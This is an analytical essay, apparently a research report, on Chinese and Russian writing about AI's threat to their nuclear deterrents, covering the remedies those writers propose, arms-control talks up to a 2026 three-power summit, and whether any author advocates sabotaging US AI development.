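Buckley's review doesn't establish that AI can already locate China's missiles, as La Nouvelle Tribune points out, and it contains no official statement from Beijing. The accounts of it also leave out how he chose the studies and how many expressed fear. According to Bresnick, Chinese strategists and academics have published thousands of articles, reports and commentaries on the military uses of AI and related technology. Anyone looking for a hundred that mention a particular worry could probably find them. The review is good evidence that the fear is current and that people inside military institutions express it, but it can't show how widespread the fear is.

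La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the fear could make China less willing to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal. It also cites recent Chinese activity, including a submarine's test of a long-range missile in July 2026 and a meeting Xi led that month on military uses of AI. These events are consistent with a worried leadership, but a navy has to test its missiles anyway, and military AI also includes uses such as logistics and drones.

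### What the United States is known to have

Chinese authors' claims about image analysis are their best supported. Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, began in 2017, and in May 2026 Yuan cited both a new book on it and a Chatham House article on the use of AI in the war with Iran. But recognising a launcher in an image is only part of the task, which also requires photographing the right place at the right time and tracking the launcher when it moves.

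The United States has also been developing satellites whose radar could follow moving vehicles, partly to replace ageing aircraft that did this work. Satellites pass every day over central China, where an aircraft couldn't safely circle in a war. How well these satellites work and how many the United States will have are mostly secret.

If a radar satellite can usefully watch the ground within 1,000 kilometres of the point beneath it, it covers about 3.1 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. With about 160 such satellites, an average of one would be watching any given place, but if they were scattered at random, the place would be unwatched 37% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 750. Well-chosen orbits would lower the number, while mountains that block the radar's view would raise it. Commercial companies already operate thousands of communications satellites,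 so several hundred radar satellites would be expensive but conceivable.

In an analysis carried by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even very advanced AI might struggle to separate a submarine's sounds from the ocean's background noise or to find a mobile missile hidden under a bridge. A radar that detects movement can lose a vehicle that stops. An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air at the same time, with no room for error, against an opponent who was adapting too.

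There is little public evidence of a dedicated search for mobile missiles. The 2018 Reuters report that Ding and Jiang rely on supports the claim that the Pentagon was interested and spending money, but it isn't evidence of what the software could do eight years later.

The case is stronger for AI in nuclear command. Yuan writes that nuclear-armed states are already integrating AI into it, and Strategic Command's wish to do so is public. But using AI to speed up staff work doesn't locate hidden launchers. On submarines, the public record is mostly plans, such as the AUKUS sensor networks, and scenarios, such as OpenAI's.

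Public evidence supports the Chinese authors who write that AI "could" expose China's nuclear deterrent, but some write as if the United States could already do it, which goes beyond that evidence. They might still be right, because a government that could track every Chinese launcher would keep that secret, though it would also keep a failed programme secret.

### AI's place among China's worries

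Ranking AI against other threats is hard because Chinese writers usually treat it as making those threats worse. If AI guides an American interceptor, one author may list the danger under missile defence and another under AI.

Missile defence still seems to come first when Chinese security experts explain their concerns to Americans. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* uses it as the example of a Chinese view that Americans should understand when they discuss China's nuclear weapons. The paper also says that experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes in the other side's technology and less sensitive to changes in their own, which is a reason to treat any list of threats, including an American one, with caution.

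Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that any of these technologies is the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. He accepts that US missile defence, accurate weapons and surveillance, especially from space, have influenced Chinese thinking. But he argues that Xi expected relations with Washington to worsen, came to see an existential threat, and wants a larger arsenal to change how the United States treats China.

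His argument rests partly on timing. American capabilities have mostly improved gradually and fairly openly. China didn't greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced a vast missile-defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002, but it later built three large silo fields at once. The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause of the expansion, since United Daily News reports that Xi started it about ten years ago, around the time the Pentagon was just setting up Project Maven. AI could still have given him a reason to continue.

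Zhao also thinks silos are a poor answer to missile defence, because China could have spent the money on missiles that manoeuvre or take unexpected routes, as Russia did. This is a good argument about missile defence, but it is weaker if China's fear was that its mobile launchers would be found. Silos don't depend on concealment, so better tracking of mobile launchers doesn't make them more vulnerable. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the roughly 320 new silos would need about 640, over a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. Zhao himself says that large numbers of silos may be particularly helpful against a disarming strike. They would also suit a leader who wanted to launch on warning, or one who wanted the arsenal of a great power.

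Zhao also notes that shortly before foreign researchers discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were arguing that the deterrent remained largely credible and needed only modest improvements. In private conversations with Zhao, many Chinese nuclear experts still didn't understand the military reason for the build-up. The government never defended the silos as a response to American weapons. State media called them windmills, and officials later said that China was modernising its arsenal for reliability and safety. Zhao argues that if US capabilities had been the main cause of the build-up, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

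The government's silence is a weaker point than the experts' surprise, because governments have obvious reasons not to admit that an enemy might be able to disarm them. The experts' surprise suggests that Xi acted with more urgency than they were expressing, and for reasons they didn't share or didn't know. According to Zhao, Xi has sidelined the traditional nuclear experts in policymaking and freed the military from earlier restraints. The tone of a university journal article, whether alarmed or calm, may therefore be a poor guide to how alarmed Xi is.

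Hostility and technology also aren't fully separate causes. A Chinese planner might think of the danger as the chance that the United States would want to strike, multiplied by the chance that a strike would work. A tracking system would then hardly matter if a friendly country had it. Zhao argues that the first of these chances changed more than the second in the years when China decided on its build-up. If he's right, better relations should slow the build-up even while American AI keeps improving. They should make much less difference if fear of the technology is driving it.

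### The Russian texts

Russian writers sound urgent about the disarming strike, but seldom about AI. Rogozin and Putin spoke as if American plans and weapons for such a strike already existed, but they were referring to conventional missiles. Fazletdinov and Lumpov think the United States can't yet carry out the attack they describe, though they want new units to defeat it. No Russian text discussed so far gives a date for AI that could track mobile launchers.

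The Russian texts also do not rank AI first among threats to the deterrent. Putin's 2024 policy leaves AI out, and most of the experts surveyed in 2021 named space weapons. Puranen and Kukkola found a wider Russian tendency to see AI as a threat, but it concerns military power as a whole.

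## What do these writers propose to do about the threat?

Most of the remedies in Chinese and Russian writing would help against a disarming strike with or without AI. They aim to increase the number of warheads that would reach their targets in retaliation. For a state with *N* warheads, that number is roughly

*N* × *s* × *c* × *d*

where *s* is the share that survives the attack, *c* is the share of survivors that receive an order to fire, and *d* is the share of those that get past missile defences.

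Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them. The order to fire reaches 80% of the surviving warheads, and defences stop half of those launched. Each row below changes one of these assumptions.

| Change | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Twice as many warheads | 12 |
| 10% survive instead of 5% | 12 |
| The order reaches every survivor | 7.5 |
| Defences stop a quarter instead of half | 9 |
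| Half the force launches before the attack lands | 78 |

Launching on warning helps far more than the other remedies, because half the force no longer has to survive an attack, but it is also the most likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. An attacker could respond to any of these changes, for example by building more interceptors, so the gains might not last.

### More warheads and silos

In May 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of the Chinese nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, called for China to have 1,000 warheads and at least 100 of its newest intercontinental missiles to restrain an increasingly hostile United States. The following year, foreign researchers found hundreds of new silos in satellite pictures of three sites near Yumen, Hami and Ordos.

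*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a paper for a research centre at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cites the Pentagon's figures for China's arsenal: 200 warheads in 2020, 600 in 2024 and a projected 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon expects growth to continue until at least 2035.

The roughly 320 new silos make retaliation more likely even if most of them are empty. Suppose China hides 100 missiles among them, and an attacker has 320 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker doesn't know which silos hold missiles, it has to fire one warhead at each silo, and about 20 missiles survive. If it does know, it can fire three at each loaded silo, and on average fewer than one missile survives.

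AI could therefore matter even for silos, because software that tracked every lorry and crane at the three sites for years might identify which silos hold missiles. China could make that information useless by loading every silo, but it would need about 320 missiles.

### Can AI explain the build-up?

The timing of the build-up suggests that AI wasn't its original cause, and so do changes in a Chinese military textbook. When a US Air Force research institute compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy*, it found, according to Cheng, that references to limits on China's nuclear forces had disappeared. Restraint was therefore already weakening before most of the Chinese articles on AI and nuclear weapons came out.

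Cheng reviews analysts' explanations for China's nuclear build-up, which include US missile defences, smaller American nuclear weapons, a possible war over Taiwan, ambitions for great-power status and the closed circle around Xi, but she does not list AI.

If fear of AI had since become a reason for China to continue its buildup, its arsenal might have grown faster as AI improved. The Pentagon's estimates rose by about 100 warheads a year from 2020 to 2024, but the FAS estimate of 620 for 2026 is barely above the Pentagon's for 2024. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the two organisations use different methods and new warheads take years to produce.

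The types of weapon China buys might be a better test. A military that expected its mobile launchers to become easy to find would spend less on them and more on silo-based missiles that it could fire quickly. China has built silos, but at a parade in September 2025 it also displayed the DF-61, a new intercontinental missile on a road-mobile launcher, so its leaders evidently haven't given up on hiding their missiles.

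### Hiding and hardening

Chinese state media reported in 2009 that the missile force had dug some 5,000 kilometres of tunnels. Chinese authors suggest ways to fool recognition software, and Russian authors suggest decoys, frequent moves and lasers against satellites. All of these measures would raise the share of weapons that survives an attack.

The defender can't easily check whether such tricks work, because only the attacker knows what its software recognises. A country could keep spending money on decoys for years after they had stopped fooling anyone. It could train its own software on pictures of its launchers and test what fools it, but the attacker's software might have different weaknesses.

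Hardening helps less. Thicker concrete helps against near misses, but accurate weapons make those rarer, and hardening does not protect a mobile launcher on the road.

### Early warning counterstrike

"Early warning counterstrike" is the Chinese term for launch on warning. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines soon after launch, and radars pick up the missiles once they come over the horizon. Leaders then decide whether to fire back before the attack lands. Silos suit this approach because their missiles can always stand ready and have fixed links to headquarters.

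Cheng thinks China is probably adopting early warning counterstrike. She counts three probable warning satellites, which China says are for telecommunications, and names five sites with large warning radars, from Xinjiang in the far west to Heilongjiang in the north-east. In 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China was bringing its newer silos into the system, but it isn't clear how many will be on alert. China also fired a missile over the Pacific that year, its first such test outside its own territory in 44 years. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst, suggests the test may have been meant to simulate an early warning counterstrike.

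Early warning counterstrike works best against ballistic missiles, because cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat and don't follow predictable paths. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find that PLA authors want to detect cruise missiles and bombers mainly for air and missile defence, not to trigger a nuclear launch. Early warning counterstrike is therefore a poor answer to the drones and conventional missiles that some Chinese writers expect AI to guide to China's launchers, and a drone already circling overhead would give almost no warning.

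False alarms are the main danger. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists expects Chinese leaders to have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. A false alarm, or a conventional missile mistaken for a nuclear one, could lead China to use nuclear weapons first despite its no-first-use pledge.

The United States reduces the risk of false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. In 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to report American missiles, but it would not have caused the same error in radar.

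Richter and Tom think China probably lacks such a rule. Several PLA-linked studies use machine learning to merge data from different sensors into a single result, which is faster and still works if one sensor fails. But an operator who sees only the result may not know whether the satellite and radar data agree, or whether a strong false signal from one has outweighed the lack of a signal from the other.

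Other evidence suggests that the PLA puts speed first. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* treats rapid response and high alert as essential for land-based missiles and says very little about false alarms. In November 2025 the National Defense University praised an official at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

Chinese engineers linked to the PLA's early-warning academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In July 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* used the 1983 incident and an American false alarm of 1980 to argue against automatic retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised their readiness. Richter and Tom read his warning as indirect criticism of China's own plans.

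They concede that outsiders can't be very confident about any of this. Engineering journals are very unlikely to print rules on who must confirm an attack, so the absence of such rules from published studies is weak evidence that China doesn't have them. China could also give itself more time by keeping the option to wait until a warhead explodes before retaliating. It could accept the risk of waiting if enough mobile launchers and submarines were likely to survive, so better American tracking of them would make waiting harder.

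### A nuclear threat against conventional attack

Some Chinese military writers would threaten a nuclear response to deter conventional attacks on China's nuclear missiles. The *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 text on the missile force, lists conventional attacks on nuclear infrastructure among the situations for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence". It also reaffirms no first use. Cheng takes this to mean that China might make nuclear threats without carrying them out, and notes another analyst's view that the text could be a bluff.

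Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, says that some Chinese oppose the country's no-first-use pledge because they fear US missile defences and conventional strikes on China's nuclear forces. Pan Zhenqiang, also a retired major general, supports the pledge and says that only a minority want to abandon it. In 2022 Song Minghang, a master's student in Shanghai, analysed a hypothetical Chinese nuclear first strike on the United States. He concluded that US defences would stop all but a small number of missiles, so China should keep the pledge for practical reasons.

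### Weapons that evade defences

In March 2018 Putin presented a group of new Russian weapons designed to defeat missile defences. He described them as a response to the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting such defences, and to the American interceptors deployed since then. Each avoids defences in a different way:

- Avangard is a glider that a ballistic missile carries up and releases, after which it manoeuvres at very high speed, so a defender can't calculate in advance where it will be.
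- Sarmat is a heavy silo-based missile with enough range to approach the United States over the South Pole, away from defences that mainly face north.
- Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that flies low and can take a very long way round.
- Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone, avoids missile defences entirely.

Avangard entered service in December 2019, and Russia has deployed about a dozen. Sarmat flew successfully in 2022, but a failure in September 2024 left a large crater at its test site. In October 2025 Russia's military chief reported that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Putin announced a test of Poseidon a few days later. Outsiders can't easily confirm these claims. Another weapon from the 2018 speech, the air-launched Kinzhal missile, was easier to stop than Putin had said. US officials confirmed that an American-made Patriot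 system shot one down over Ukraine in May 2023.

These weapons still have to survive the first strike. If an attack had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 12 Avangard silos, there would be a 54% chance of losing all of them. The Russian programme therefore makes much more sense as an answer to missile defence, the reason Putin gave, than as a response mainly to better tracking.

Russian leaders have continued to give the same reason. In May 2026 Putin and Xi issued a joint statement condemning President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield and what they called Washington's "irresponsible" nuclear policy (Gulf Today, 2026).

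The Rocket Force studies in Buckley's *New York Times* review explore how AI could provide a similar advantage. A missile's onboard software could detect an approaching interceptor and choose the best moment to turn. Turning early gives the interceptor time to correct its course, and every turn reduces the missile's speed and range. Software could also plan a route around known radars before launch. It is unclear from press accounts of Buckley's review whether China has built anything like this. A better route also wouldn't help a missile already destroyed on the ground.

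### Russia's warning network

Russia relies on launch on warning more openly than China. In December 2022 Putin said that once Russia's warning system detects an incoming missile attack, hundreds of Russian missiles take off and nobody can stop them. He said so publicly to convince Washington that a disarming strike would hit empty silos.

The warning comes from satellites and from radars around Russia's borders. Russia's old satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and it began launching replacements, called Tundra, that November. It had launched six by the end of 2022, though outside observers doubt that all of them still work. With fewer satellites, Russia depends more on radar, which detects a missile later and leaves less time to decide.

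The radars are also large, fixed and fairly easy to damage. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit one near Armavir, in southern Russia. An attacker wouldn't need AI to find them. Destroying several could delay Russia's missiles with less effort than attacking the missiles one by one.

Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, and said it would radically improve China's defences. China was therefore already interested in faster warning before outsiders discovered its new silo fields.

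### Agreements on human control

The official agreements deal with whether humans or AI make military decisions, and none of them covers the use of AI to find launchers and submarines. Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's white paper a year later went back to broader, vaguer wording.

The papers by Sisson and Jiang in September 2026 went further. They came out of a dialogue that Brookings and CISS have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wanted only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, or attacking nuclear command systems, on its own. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same words for very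 different amounts of automation.

Jiang's third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could quickly tell the other that an attack was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has doubts about the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks Beijing may need days to agree on a response. If so, Chinese officials might not be authorized to speak in time for a hotline to help in a crisis lasting minutes.

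### The Shenzhen summit

Arms control had also come up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), he called that conversation just the beginning. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of all three leaders.

In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Xinhua published in full, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration doesn't mention AI. Lotz (2026) points out in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that it contains no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiations.

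Xi did raise AI with Trump in a separate meeting that day, saying the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to keep it under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". That phrase describes relations in general, including trade and drug enforcement, and doesn't commit either country to protecting the other's ability to retaliate.

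The strongest claim about AI came a day later from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In an interview covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then spoke of "no major military operation" starting without a human. The second version would allow much more automation, since a drone attack on a single launcher might not count as a major operation.

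The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. For now it is weaker than the 2024 statement, which both governments published.

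### Would any of this limit tracking?

None of these agreements or proposals would stop a country from using AI to track nuclear forces. Suppose American software followed every Chinese launcher, worked out the best moment to strike and gave a president the plan. If the president read it and approved the attack, a human would have made the decision, so the system would comply with the 2024 statement, both versions of Bessent's understanding and Jiang's ban. Jiang and Ding had warned a year earlier that American AI could find launchers and submarines, but the proposals reported from Jiang's 2026 paper don't address that danger. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun's earlier proposal to ban autonomous attacks on nuclear facilities wouldn't restrict the search for nuclear forces either.

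A limit on tracking would be very hard to verify, because the same satellites can watch crops, ships and missile launchers, and outsiders can't see what the software is set to detect. A limit would also clash with older arms control methods. US and Soviet treaties protected each side's satellites from interference and banned deliberate concealment that made it harder to count weapons. Each government let the other see some of its forces in return for knowing how many missiles the other had.

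### Why Beijing may resist arms limits

The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if Washington did the same, but warned that American missile defences in space could upset the balance. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing still expects the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first, although Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

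AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives the obvious reason for China's reluctance to accept nuclear limits: its arsenal is smaller. China may also fear that too few of its weapons would survive an attack. If better tracking reduced the share of launchers likely to survive from 10% to 2%, China would need five times as many launchers for the same number to survive. A planner who thought that might happen would be reluctant to accept a fixed limit now. Inspections would also require China to reveal details of its forces that could help an attacker find them.

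The same fear could make Beijing want an agreement to cut American nuclear forces. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 475 intercontinental launchers would take 950 warheads. The United States has about 1,770 deployed, but it couldn't do this if it had only 500. Such cuts would do much less to reduce the threat from AI-guided conventional missiles and drones, so a Chinese government that feared those most would want limits on them as well.

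## Does any of this writing favour preventive action against US AI development?

None of the Chinese and Russian texts discussed so far recommends attacking or sabotaging American AI development. Some newer texts come closer, but they don't recommend it either. Several authors write that AI makes striking first more tempting, but they are nearly always describing a crisis or war in which both sides already have the weapons, and most present the temptation as a danger.

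Some Americans expect China to go further than Chinese writers do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a state making an aggressive bid to dominate AI would face "preventive sabotage by rivals". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published.

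### The sabotage thesis

Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises their reasoning. A state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project in either case. They might threaten cyberattacks on it, and the threat alone might be enough. This arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

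*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the US think tank IAPS, says the sabotage might involve cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies needed to train the most advanced AI. TIME's op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case and predicts that Xi or Putin "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, repeats that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

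The thesis is a deduction from what any government in that position would want, so it could be right even if no Chinese author had written anything like it. But the first claim in the IAPS restatement is about what China will expect, and Chinese writing is one source of evidence on that.

Its supporters call the same sabotage "preventive" in one place and "preemptive" in another. It would nearly always be preventive, since the point is to act before the superintelligence exists. Most Chinese nuclear writers discuss a narrower danger. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence could still fear that American software will find its launchers, and it could respond by building more of them.

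### What would count as favouring preventive action

A text favours preventive action against US AI development if its author does all of the following:

- names AI laboratories, data centres, chips or staff as targets;
- argues that waiting makes matters worse;
- recommends attack or sabotage before the feared weapon exists.

An article would count as favouring preventive action if, for example, it urged China to destroy an American computing centre this year because a system trained there might be able to track every Chinese submarine in five years. Only predicting that some country might do this would not be enough, because the prediction could equally be a warning.

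Launching on warning is not preventive action against US AI development. Neither is attacking satellites or seabed sensors during a war, because that equipment already works, or stealing an American model, because the thief wants the technology to work.

The test could miss an author who only hints at support for preventive action. Chinese writers sometimes criticise their own government indirectly, and a writer who favours sabotage might describe it as something a reasonable state would do. Texts that meet only part of the test are therefore worth reading closely.

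Texts that favour preventive action are hard to find by keyword. In the Chinese abstract of their 2025 article, Ding and Jiang write that American military AI could easily bring about a nuclear strike that is *xianfa zhiren*. The phrase means getting the upper hand by moving first, and is usually translated into English as "pre-emptive". It doesn't by itself indicate whether the enemy was about to attack, so a search for it will mostly find texts about crises. Ding and Jiang want China to respond by improving its own AI-enabled forces, promoting global rules and looking for common ground with Washington.

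### Attack early or lose

According to Saalman's summary, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, the Tsinghua scholars who argued that AI need only weaken the credibility of retaliation, concluded that countries will face a "dilemma" between attacking too early and losing the war.

This dilemma meets the condition about waiting, because a country that holds back may lose, but it doesn't meet the others. The countries involved are already at war or close to it, and Chen and Zhu describe the dilemma without recommending a way out.

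Chen and Zhu suggest that a defender could protect its retaliatory forces by attacking the enemy's detection devices, using AI to generate data that fools the enemy's software, or deceiving the enemy about where those forces are. Attacking detection devices is the most aggressive of these measures, but it would target sensors, not the laboratory that wrote the software. Chen and Zhu also warn that such measures could worsen the security dilemma and lead to accidental escalation. Elsewhere in their report, they say that a country could restore stability by hardening its silos against a first strike.

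In 2023 Zhu, Chen and two colleagues surveyed proposals for governing AI's effects on international security. Some proposals borrow from arms control, some would completely ban lethal autonomous weapons, and others would set rules for how the technology develops. They expected none of these approaches to prevail in the short term. At least in their published work, they were concerned about a dilemma but did not advocate sabotage.

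Qi Haotian describes a similar trap in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua. He writes that better reconnaissance and strike technology could make the stronger side both able and tempted to destroy the other's second-strike forces. The weaker side could then "in theory" have to use its own nuclear missiles or lose them, but Qi's remedy is for both countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

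The other Chinese writing offers weaker support for preventive action. Huang Zhong thought a state losing an AI-driven war might turn to tactical nuclear weapons, but he was describing a war already under way. The three naval officers who proposed destroying American undersea sensors at a "key opportunity" may have meant before a war. If so, their plan comes closest to preventive action, but its targets were existing US sensors, command networks and satellites rather than AI development.

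### The PLA on artificial general intelligence

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025), is a more promising candidate. It filled a page of *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. Both men work at the joint operations college of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. He is a more significant author than most of the university lecturers who write on AI and nuclear weapons.

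Rong and Hu write that AGI gives the attacker such an advantage that "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". In context, this reads as a warning rather than advice. They say in the same sentence that this upsets the balance between attack and defence, creates new security dilemmas and makes war more likely. Just before this, they warn that AGI could make people overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

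The article doesn't meet the condition about targets. Rong and Hu discuss autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis and battlefield deception, but never the companies or data centres that would produce AGI. It also doesn't meet the condition about timing, because in their scenario AGI already exists and armed forces are using it.

Rong and Hu don't argue for preventive action. They recommend that the PLA understand AGI, study it, supervise it more strictly and learn to work with it. However, their material could be used to support preventive action. They suggest that when two unequal opponents meet, the weaker one "may have no opportunity to act at all", which would give a country that expects to be weaker a reason to act before its rival gets AGI.

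They end by listing how to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike" among the most urgent questions. The phrase probably means an attack carried out with AGI. They don't elaborate, and guarding against one could include anything from better air defences to sabotage. An editor, Ye Chaoyang, writes in an afterword that nobody can stop technological development, a view that gives little reason to attack a data centre.

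Rong and Hu also don't mention that, two months earlier, a US congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This was an obvious example for anyone arguing for preventive action, because it was just the kind of American project they would want to stop.

Single words in the English translation are weak evidence of the article's meaning, because the translator used AI to produce it and then edited the result. According to the translator, the article's broad speculation had no visible follow-up. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

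Other PLA-affiliated researchers were more hopeful at about the same time. In an article described by Morris and Gao (2025) in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter on Chinese military writing, they expected AI to strengthen deterrence by improving perception, signalling and the speed of decisions. They also worried that AI-enhanced weapons could favour pre-emptive action over restraint in a crisis, and that rivals would find it hard to judge each other's real capabilities. They wanted new arms control mechanisms. Like many Chinese authors, they borrowed heavily from Western scholars, in this case deterrence specialists such as Alex Wilner.

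### Russian talk of striking first

At a press conference in Bishkek on 9 December 2022, Putin made the best-known Russian remark about adopting a disarming strike. He said the United States had developed the idea of a disarming strike against an enemy's command posts, and that Russia might think about borrowing it. He also claimed Russia's cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were better suited to it than America's.

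Putin was talking about command posts, so the remark doesn't meet the condition about targets. He also made no argument about AI or about a weapon that doesn't exist yet. He presented the idea as something to consider, and at the same press conference he described Russia's existing policy of launching on warning. He may have meant to frighten Washington as much as to announce a change of policy.

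The 2023 *Military Thought* article on an "operation of strategic deterrence forces" proposes much more military action than Putin's remark does, but its strikes on American missile defences would respond to a US attack. General Salyukov's call for weapons to destroy "prompt global strike" systems at the start of a war is a little closer to prevention, but it also concerns wartime strikes on systems already deployed.

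Sergei Karaganov, a Russian political scientist, is the most prominent advocate of using nuclear weapons early. In June 2023 he argued that Russia should lower its nuclear threshold and, if its warnings failed, strike targets in several European countries to make the West stop supporting Ukraine. Other Russian scholars publicly criticised the proposal.

Karaganov meets the condition about waiting, because he thought delay would lead to a larger war, and he recommended an attack rather than just predicting one. But he was objecting to European support for Ukraine, more than a year into the war, not to American AI. His article shows that a well-connected Russian can openly call for a nuclear first strike, so fear of sounding extreme is a poor explanation for any Russian silence about sabotaging data centres, a much milder proposal.

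### Chinese replies to the sabotage thesis

Four Chinese-language web searches found no replies to Hendrycks and his co-authors and no proposals for preventive strikes on AI projects or data centres. Most of the results were in English, which suggests that the searches reached the American debate more than the Chinese one. Chinese academic databases are also only partly open to foreigners. The searches have no bearing on whether Russian authors have replied.

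The closest thing to a reply to the sabotage thesis is an article by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *The Journal of International Studies*. They discuss the wider habit of comparing AI with nuclear technology, a comparison on which the thesis depends. They don't mention the thesis itself, although they cite material from as late as April 2025, a month after it came out.

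They think the comparison is flawed in two ways. It treats AI and nuclear weapons as alike because each stood out from the other technologies of its time, but that doesn't show that the two technologies work in the same way. It also treats US-Chinese rivalry as a repeat of the Cold War, ignoring the two countries' economic ties and the influence of everyone else.

Su Ruolin and Jia compare AI to solar power, borrowing a contrast between solar and nuclear energy that the environmental activist Denis Hayes drew in the 1970s. Nuclear technology needs scarce materials and large, centrally controlled facilities, while AI spreads through open software and people keep finding new uses for it. If this is right, sabotage would be a poor way to stop AI, because destroying one project would leave the knowledge behind it intact.

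Supporters of the thesis can reasonably reply that the most advanced models need enormous computing centres, which are much harder to build and hide than a solar panel. Sabotage might delay the leading project by a year or two, even if it did not affect smaller models, and that might be long enough for a close rival to catch up.

Su Ruolin and Jia also argue that nobody can know in advance what dangers AI will create or where they will appear. With nuclear technology, regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know who has it. Their argument is a bigger problem for the sabotage thesis, because a government has to recognise a dangerous project before it can threaten it. If an American company trained ten large models in a year and only one might turn out to be superintelligent, a rival would have to attack all ten, guess which one it was, or wait until that was obvious and perhaps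 too late to act.

Finally, they think technology blockades backfire because the target develops its own substitutes. They were writing about American export controls on chips and used DeepSeek as their example. The same reasoning would discourage Chinese sabotage, which might lead the United States to spend more on AI and guard it better. It would apply less to an attack that destroyed equipment the United States couldn't quickly replace.

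Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the 2026 collection, fears that governments will increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile acts, and that a cyber incident involving AI could look like deliberate escalation. Mutual sabotage would make such mistakes more likely, because American engineers who expected Chinese attacks might blame China for an ordinary data centre failure. Xiao proposes expert dialogues, talks on safety testing and better communication about major incidents.

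### Why might the authors say nothing?

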